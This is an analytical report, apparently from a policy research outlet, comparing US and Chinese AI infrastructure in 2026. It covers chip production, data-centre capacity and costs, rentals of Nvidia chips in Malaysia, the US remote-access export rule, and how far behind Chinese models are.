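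The next generation of chips probably won't change this comparison much. Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and Xu said the 960 series would double the 950's speed and bandwidth. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in FP4 speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. By Patel's rule of thumb, each new Nvidia generation triples or quadruples performance while the price rises by half or doubles, which cuts the cost of hardware per unit of compute by at least a third. Because hardware makes up 70% of the total cost, one generation saves at least 23% of that total, about twice what China saves on buildings and power.

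### How many chips China can make

Chinese buyers can't get as many chips as they want in 2026, though the cost comparison assumes they can. Epoch AI's median estimate, based on where the memory for each chip would come from, is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of standard HBM | 750,000 |
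| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, whose memory has only 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, where bandwidth matters least. The 320,000 950DTs would fill only half of the 1 GW site described above, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If every chip on the list drew 1.5 kilowatts, roughly what the CloudMatrix and the Atlas need per chip, Huawei's whole output would draw a little over 2 GW.

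Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in total compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, which would bring the national total to 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's main domestic rival, Cambricon, has a new chip with more than 700 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 196 gigabytes of HBM, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. The chip is faster than Huawei's 950DT but needs twice as much HBM, which China lacks.

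Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. For 2025, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours strict export controls, cited figures from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to 400,000 (people familiar with Huawei's plans), and doubled the highest to get an aggressive case of 800,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for that year, so American officials seem to have badly underestimated Huawei, perhaps because they didn't know how many foreign parts it had stored. This makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. For 2026, McGuire assumed 1 million chips in his median case and 2 million in his aggressive one, and even the aggressive case gives Huawei only about 4 or 5% of Nvidia's compute.

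Huawei's revenue forecast offers a rough check on Epoch AI's figures of 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. At prices from the start of the year, that many 950PRs and 910Cs would bring in $12.5 billion. The 950DT would add more, but it was due to go on sale only in the last quarter.

China's supply of HBM will probably shrink before it grows. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share this year. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's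 output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Smuggling can't fill the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. That cost is a low estimate, because The Standard reports that HBM on China's grey market costs several times what foreign buyers pay.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

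China could get more compute quickly by importing Nvidia's H200. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales, and in January the US government began reviewing applications case by case. The rules cap exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers, require testing in the United States and impose a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any one year until 2028 or 2029.

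Nvidia has delivered few H200 chips to China. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worries that the H200s could contain hidden vulnerabilities. In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips, on condition that they use them only in Hong Kong (BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*).

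On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether sales would resume, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. ChinaTalk's figure for an eight-chip board implies a price of about $27,000 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the 600,000 at another time or to intermediaries elsewhere, or the figure is too high.

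If it is right, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and they would fill about 0.8 GW of data-centre capacity. They would also be better value than Huawei's. At $27,000 per chip plus the full tariff and the same $13,000 for other hardware, a Chinese H200 site would cost 1.3 times as much as an American GB200 site per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.9 times as much per unit of arithmetic. For a site using Huawei's 950DT, the figures are 1.7 and 4.3. McGuire thought in 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, as a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Beijing has since kept out the better ones too, so it now seems more likely that it is willing to pay extra for compute, and to have less of it for a few years, to build up its own chipmakers.

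## Where is the capacity being built, and who can use it?

The United States has a little over twice as much data-centre capacity as China, but since 2022 it has received about seven times as much AI compute. China is putting most of its new sites in the north and north-west, where power is cheap and some earlier data centres stood largely empty. Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, mainly because US law kept those chips out of China. A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals.

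### Gigawatts and compute

SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China, run by over 60 operators. It puts China's finished capacity in autumn 2026 at just over 24 GW, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined (about 14 GW), and more than the rest of Asia (about 15 GW). The United States should reach about 56 GW by the end of the year.

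Another 50 GW of data-centre capacity is proposed in China, but only about 20 GW of it is under construction or in planning. Companies have announced the other 30 GW without starting work. The research firm BloombergNEF expects the computing capacity in active use in China to slightly more than double in five years, according to The Star. That growth, from 24 GW, would bring about half of the proposed 50 GW into use by 2031.

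American plans are harder to add up, because developers file speculative and duplicate requests for power. The data firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW to open in 2026, equal to half of China's installed base, but thought only 5 GW was under construction. SemiAnalysis disputes the 5 GW figure, since the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves.

Capacity in gigawatts says little about AI compute, as the table shows.

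| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, late 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW |
| Electricity used by data centres | 192 billion kWh (2024) | 170 billion kWh (2025) |
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | About 75% of world total | 15% |
| AI compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% of world total | About 10% |

The last row is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to estimate where chips end up, including those China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% of each year's total in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* (2026), an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures. The electricity figure for China is from Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026). It equals an average load of 19 GW,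 which is surprisingly high for 24 GW of capacity, so the official statistics probably include many small server rooms that SemiAnalysis doesn't track.

Dividing one ratio by the other gives the United States about three times as much AI compute per gigawatt of data-centre capacity as China. This is partly because many data centres do other work, such as storing files and running online shops and payment systems. China has about 22% of the data-centre capacity in the four regions that SemiAnalysis compares, but only around 11% of the world's AI chips, measured by the power they draw, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. AI chips therefore seem to fill a smaller part of China's data centres than of America's.

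Weaker chips explain much of the rest. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and mid-2026, but less than 10% of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in Ulanqab has compute equal to 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips on 221 MW of IT power, or about 560 H100s per MW. Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 480 per MW, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A new American site full of GB200s would have about 1,250. Horinger has 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

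Counting buildings is even less useful, because the sources disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That would mean China has fewer than 543, about half the number SemiAnalysis tracks there.

### East Data, West Computing

Most Chinese internet users live near the east coast, while the spare land and the surplus wind and solar power are in the west and north. In 2022 the government began a programme called "East Data, West Computing" to move computing towards the power. Its eight national hubs are the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, the Chengdu-Chongqing area, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Eastern hubs are supposed to handle work that needs an immediate response, such as guiding self-driving cars, and western ones to train models and store data.

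A hub gets investment and better network access, but its data centres must meet targets for efficiency and utilisation. New ones must also get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, though they can meet this target by buying certificates. The north and north-west now have more than half of the country's planned capacity, and BloombergNEF expects them to overtake the established cities by 2028.

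The best-known new sites are in Ulanqab, a city of under two million people about 350 km north-west of Beijing. Olcott and Wu count 89 data centres there, built or planned, and quote an unnamed executive who puts total commitments at 15 GW. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* gives a newer official count of 109 signed projects and reports that AI accounts for more than 90% of the city's computing capacity. Alibaba, Huawei and Apple have data centres in the city, and the AI developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are building there. Another operator, ZData, is converting a closed secondary school into a data centre.

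Most of the 15 GW doesn't exist yet. Ulanqab's data centres used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026, according to Global Times (2026). Those totals are equivalent to average loads of 0.5 GW and 1.0 GW. Even after doubling in 2026, consumption would have to double almost four more times for the average load to reach 15 GW.

Cheap electricity (about 5 cents per kWh) and cold weather attract developers to many parts of Inner Mongolia. Ulanqab is also close to Beijing. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 200 km through optical fibre, so the round trip to the capital takes at least 3.5 milliseconds. Global Times reports an actual delay of less than five, which is short enough for inference as well as training. The programme's division of labour suits AI less well than self-driving cars, because a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer and its users wouldn't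 notice another 30 milliseconds.

Water doesn't yet limit the city's growth, although the region is prone to drought. Data centres used 1.54 million cubic metres in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's consumption, at a modest rate of 0.36 litres per kWh. At that rate, 15 GW running all year would need about 47 million cubic metres, or 10% of the city's current consumption. Ulanqab forbids data centres to cool with groundwater, but it produces about 72 million tonnes of treated waste water a year, which would be enough if other users didn't need it. Denser AI servers could raise or lower the rate.

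The city earns little from its computing industry, which had revenue of 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in 2025 and paid 368 million yuan in tax. A data centre there creates about 100 jobs for every 6.7 hectares. One local official told Global Times that the city risked becoming just a landlord of server rooms.

China's central government may soon spend much more on computing. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a draft plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. According to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and link them into one national network by 2028. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, and government borrowing would provide most of the money. Officials haven't confirmed the plan, and its details may change.

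Even at full size, the plan would average $59 billion a year. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on course to invest about $100 billion in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網, up from $35 billion in 2024. Private companies would therefore remain the main investors in Chinese AI infrastructure.

### How the American pattern differs

Companies in the United States choose their own sites, and no American programme assigns training to one region and inference to another. Lately they have chosen mostly by how soon they can get power. Northern Virginia grew first, but its grid is now crowded. Texas has attracted many of the largest new campuses, including Abilene, partly because developers could build gas plants there without waiting for the grid. New transmission lines are rarely a quick remedy, since they take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to an International Energy Agency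 estimate cited by Yew and Wen.

Chinese companies also choose their sites, but local governments prepare whole districts for them in advance. Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab should have 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, nearly as much as Abilene's 820 MW. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that 420 MW of Envision's own wind turbines should supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases. That is plausible, because turbines in the area average 35 to 40% of their maximum output over a year, so Envision's would average roughly 160 MW for a load of 240 MW.

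Technology companies in both countries own some of the data centres they use and rent others. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, will be using about 5.3 GW in China by the end of 2026, more than any other company, and rents almost all of it. Alibaba will have about 3.9 GW, some rented and some owned, while Huawei builds nearly all of its 1 GW itself.

### Why cheap sites can stand idle

After a building rush between 2021 and 2024, some data centres in western China have run at only 20 to 30% of capacity, against an official target of 60%, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* in The Strategist, an Australian think-tank's journal. These rates are the low end for one part of the country, not a national average.

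Weak networks were one cause, as many remote sites didn't have enough fibre to move large amounts of data quickly and operators had to pay for more fibre. Customers in the east then had little reason to send their work away, particularly as Beijing and Shanghai offered more generous computing vouchers than most western cities did.

Local governments had also built ahead of demand. Officials wanted investment and growth, so they offered subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Even provinces outside the programme joined in. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres, hoping to become a hub. Guizhou, often described as the programme's success story, still hasn't made a profit on its data centres. Xi Jinping asked in a speech whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

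Some of the empty space wasn't suitable for AI. A hall designed for traditional racks can't take modern AI racks without new power and cooling equipment. Sites with different makers' chips also can't easily share work, because each make needs its own software.

By late 2026 weak demand had largely stopped being a problem. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use so much compute that chip rental prices in China are rising, and Világgazdaság reports that oversupply no longer looks like a serious danger. Rents wouldn't rise if many usable AI chips were idle. Yet Goldman Sachs found in July that customers were filling new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. Some halls are still empty, now usually because tenants can't get chips.

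The old utilisation figures no longer describe AI data centres, and there is no newer national rate to show how much has changed. Older sites with poor connections may still be little used. Beijing evidently thinks overbuilding could return. It has barred new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50% utilisation, and big projects now need national approval before construction starts.

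### Does cost decide location?

A 100 MW data centre costs about the same to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, according to *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study from the research organisation GovAI. Construction is cheaper in the UAE and permits are faster, but the United States has cheaper energy, a more favourable climate and an established data-centre industry. Cost alone, then, hasn't drawn American companies to the UAE.

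The study calls its estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a site of 100 MW or more in the UAE. It also leaves out differences in how long large sites take to connect to the grid. Carnegie's financial model, which includes delays, ranks the UAE slightly ahead of the United States.

If GovAI's totals are roughly right, American companies must have other reasons to build in the Gulf. The study suggests subsidies, the business deals that come with local investment, an expectation that costs will fall, and protection against delays at home. China's discount, about 12% of the annual total with identical chips, is larger than any GovAI found in the UAE, but American hyperscalers can't get it because export controls keep their best chips out of China.

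Chinese companies can build data centres cheaply at home but can't legally import the best chips, so they use those chips in data centres abroad.

### Renting in Malaysia

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become the main place where Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips. US export controls have stopped them from importing such chips since 2022, but until recently nothing clearly prevented them from using the chips remotely in other countries. As a result, they leased computing power across South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

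In one March 2026 deal, the company Aolani was to buy 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. A cluster of that size needs only about 70 MW but has nearly as much compute as Huawei's whole Horinger campus.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies use. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models is higher, at about a third (the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s), because the chips abroad are in much bigger clusters. If nearly all of the rented chips are in large clusters, the two shares imply that about 40% of the compute Chinese companies use is in clusters too small to train those models.

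China's overseas supply was growing quickly. Between January and October 2026, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's entire output for the year is about 880,000.

One company can run a data centre's building while a second owns the chips and a third rents them from the second, so it is easy to lose track of whose compute it is.

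| Site | Runs the building | Owns or operates the chips | Uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | VNET | Possibly ByteDance | Possibly ByteDance |
| YTL campus, Johor | YTL | Speedmatrix | Alibaba, reportedly |
| Aolani cluster, Malaysia | Not public | Aolani | ByteDance |

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singaporean company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data centres. An Alibaba subsidiary had also lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix, secured against computer equipment, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connections. The United States blacklisted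 Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies in late November.

National shares of compute depend on whether researchers count chips by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's figure of about 10% for China is based on location, so a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian. Its finding that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 is based on ownership, and includes chips they keep abroad or rent to others. Neither figure measures use, and Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to measure use by adding the chips that Chinese companies access remotely to those inside the country. If a fifth of Chinese companies' compute is abroad, counting by use would raise China's share from about 10% to between 12 and 13%.

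### The remote-access rule

US export restrictions used to depend mainly on where a chip went and who received it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, previously advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Under the November rule, restrictions also depend on who uses the chip. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside China now needs a licence if they know the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power.

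The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer B200s, which fill four racks. A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several linked data centres, or by renting through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman.

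The rule also covers chips already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Data centres also need a licence to train models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, though American companies are exempt if they report each month.

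There are two large gaps. First, data centres inside the United States aren't covered, so a Chinese company could in principle rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to close that gap. Second, computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, the software that picks which video or product to show next, is exempt. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites with Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Recommending videos is a large part of ByteDance's business, and an inspector would struggle to tell from outside whether a chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

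The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had been asking Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress hasn't passed that law.

Malaysia's data centres will probably find tenants. The country has 55 in operation and 62 more approved, and analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect American cloud companies to account for much of the demand. Developers there have secured electricity for another 12.3 GW, half of China's total installed data-centre capacity. Operators that depend on Chinese tenants are worse off because they may not be able to get new chips or permission to keep renting out the old ones.

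Enforcement depends on information that hardly anyone has. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the Chinese customers of the country's data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators previously didn't have to disclose these customers, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. A landlord that supplies only space and power may not know who uses the chips in its building.

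## Do infrastructure costs affect who leads at the frontier?

China's cheaper buildings and electricity give its AI developers about 11% more compute for the same money. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. An 11% increase is small compared with that gap, worth roughly two weeks of progress, and Chinese developers benefit only if they can get the extra chips.

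### From money to capability

An AI company buys or rents chips, then uses them to improve its models and serve its users. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simplified account of how models are improved. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model (teaching it to predict a huge collection of text), and then applies other methods to bring out the abilities the model has acquired. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts.

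Developers also need chips for experiments and for answering users' prompts, which leaves fewer for training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a single pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI could hardly have spared that many, because by one estimate it used 44% of its compute to serve users.

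Pretraining has since become a small part of total compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share of later training stages will have risen from 5% to 55%.

Lower non-chip costs help mainly because the same budget pays for more servers. They also make serving users very slightly cheaper, which leaves a little more revenue for research, but they don't improve algorithms.

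Building quickly can help more than building cheaply. For example, if a developer's compute doubled every year, opening all its sites six months sooner would give it 41% more compute at any given time, since half a year's growth multiplies compute by √2. This again assumes that chips are ready when the buildings are.

### Developers' compute and spending

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes the 16-fold gap from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think-tank. The estimate includes chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. The gap is more than twice the roughly seven-to-one ratio between the two countries' total AI compute since 2022. This may be because a few developers control a larger share of the total in America than in China, but the two estimates also use different methods.

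The spending gap is much narrower than the compute gap, partly because Chinese companies get less compute per dollar when they buy Huawei's chips. In October, Meta expected to make $135 billion to $145 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). That is more than the combined spending of China's four largest technology investors, which is about $100 billion. These totals include equipment for ordinary cloud services and, in Meta's case, lease payments.

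Smaller Chinese developers lack money as well as chips. Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital restrict their access to compute, especially at startups. Qian reports that Chinese AI companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, which saves them a great deal. But DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and researchers at companies short of compute have less freedom to try new ideas.

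### How far behind are Chinese models?

On broad tests, China's lag is three or four months. Most comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag is a reasonable guide to China's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best public closed models in December. Earlier in the year, *How far behind is open-source AI?* had found a lag of 3.4 months. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, shows an average lag of four months since January.

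Narrower or less familiar tests show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Developers of open models may be training for the well-known tests, in which case the shortest estimates understate the lag.

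None of these comparisons includes models that American companies use internally but haven't released. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, and adds two months for unreleased models because Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's figures suggest a slightly larger addition. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, 6.9 points above its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's top public score rose by 9.5 points between June and November, and at that pace a 6.9-point gain takes between three and four months. With unreleased models included, China's overall lag is probably between six and eleven months.

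RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in compute. The prediction about compute has been more accurate.

### Why the lag is so small

Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so even a very large lead in compute gives only a modest lead in time. Based on the historical relationship between compute and capability, IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should put American developers about 13 months ahead, which works out to a little over three months per doubling.

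Chinese developers recover some of those months by distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the US Senate as prompting one model to produce training data for another. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges with its models, and ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. The think-tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also saves the Chinese developer's scarce compute, because much of the computation runs on the American company's servers.

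IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves 6.5, close to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI found. The match looks slightly suspect because IFP had little evidence, mainly experiments such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and because the subtraction does not account for anything else that helps Chinese developers catch up.

Several other things help trailing companies catch up. Researchers spread ideas when they gossip and change employers, and Epoch AI notes that rivals can often reconstruct a breakthrough from public information once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk says specialised training data often becomes far cheaper a few months after the leading companies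 buy it.

Distillation is becoming harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around these defences. Hiding the reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers can still see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes.

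Chinese developers also rent chips. About a fifth of the compute that Chinese companies use is abroad, and the new US remote-access rule may cut it off. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips. If each release then brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. If each brought twice the improvement, its newest model would on average be only three months older than under the current schedule.

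### Kaplan's evidence on training compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a strong model needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that they have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

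A run of that size is well within China's reach. On H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, an illustrative figure, it would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 70 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. VNET's campus in Ulanqab has more than four times that much compute. At Patel's estimate of $1.40 an hour, the chips would cost about $100 million, a tiny sum for China's largest technology companies.

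*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes reinforcement learning. In reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the figure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's very largest (the Mythos and Fable series, and probably Opus 5.5) may have exceeded it.

Anthropic's comparison of older OpenAI models shows how much training methods can matter. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Large-scale reinforcement learning accounted for most of the difference in scores.

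Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments. They also use compute to generate training data. A Chinese developer could afford Anthropic's final training run but would struggle to afford all the experiments Anthropic used to design it.

Researchers disagree about how much those experiments matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal data to examine the company's recent progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR believes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.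 METR thinks most of the increase comes from AI helping with the research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of it, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

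### What a 10% saving is worth

Cheaper buildings and power lower the cost of Chinese compute by about a tenth, so a fixed budget buys 1/0.9, or 1.11 times as much. China already has this saving, and the 16-fold gap exists in spite of it. At American prices for buildings and power, the gap would be nearly 18-fold. Using IFP's estimate that a 16-fold gap is worth 13 months, the saving is worth

$$13 \times \frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 16} \approx 0.5 \text{ months}$$

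Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, the saving is equivalent to two and a half to five weeks.

Further savings would not add much. At a Chinese site full of Huawei's 950DT chips, hardware accounts for $7.7 billion of the $9.2 billion annual cost. If the buildings and electricity were free, the same budget would buy 19% more compute, worth less than another month.

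More compute also speeds up research. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With 11% more compute for research and the same staff, progress would be about 5% faster, a gain of 18 days a year. If AI did all the labour and the number of AI workers grew with the compute, progress would be 11% faster, a gain of 40 days a year. These gains would accumulate and could exceed the half-month estimate over several years.

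For the 16-fold gap, however, the formula implies that American developers make software progress 3.5 times as fast as Chinese developers with equal staff. If nothing else affected progress, China's lag would grow by many months every year. It evidently isn't growing that fast, which suggests that Chinese developers get much of their progress from others' work. If so, an extra 11% of their own compute may matter even less than the formula implies.

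Chip shortages reduce the value of the saving further. A developer that can't get more chips has to spend the money on researchers or data instead. Even if developers could buy all the chips they wanted, an 11% boost to the $100 billion that China's four largest technology investors are spending would be worth $11 billion, about one month of Meta's investment.

### Does the race justify looser rules?

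Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, describes a set of "but China" arguments against regulating or slowing American AI. One is that abundant electricity will let China win. People could use the cost gap in the same way, arguing that if China can build data centres for half the price, America must build faster and drop the rules that hold its companies back.

Relaxing permits or grid rules would do little to lower wages or equipment prices, but it could shorten delays, which matter more. If American developers' compute doubles every year, opening every new site a year late would leave them with half the compute they would otherwise have. On IFP's scale, that would shorten their lead by 3.3 months. This is an extreme case, since a moratorium in one state delays only some sites and developers can build elsewhere. Still, the potential loss makes faster grid connections a serious aim. The AI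 Futures Project, a forecasting group, grants that China has a big infrastructure advantage but still expects compute to decide the race in America's favour.

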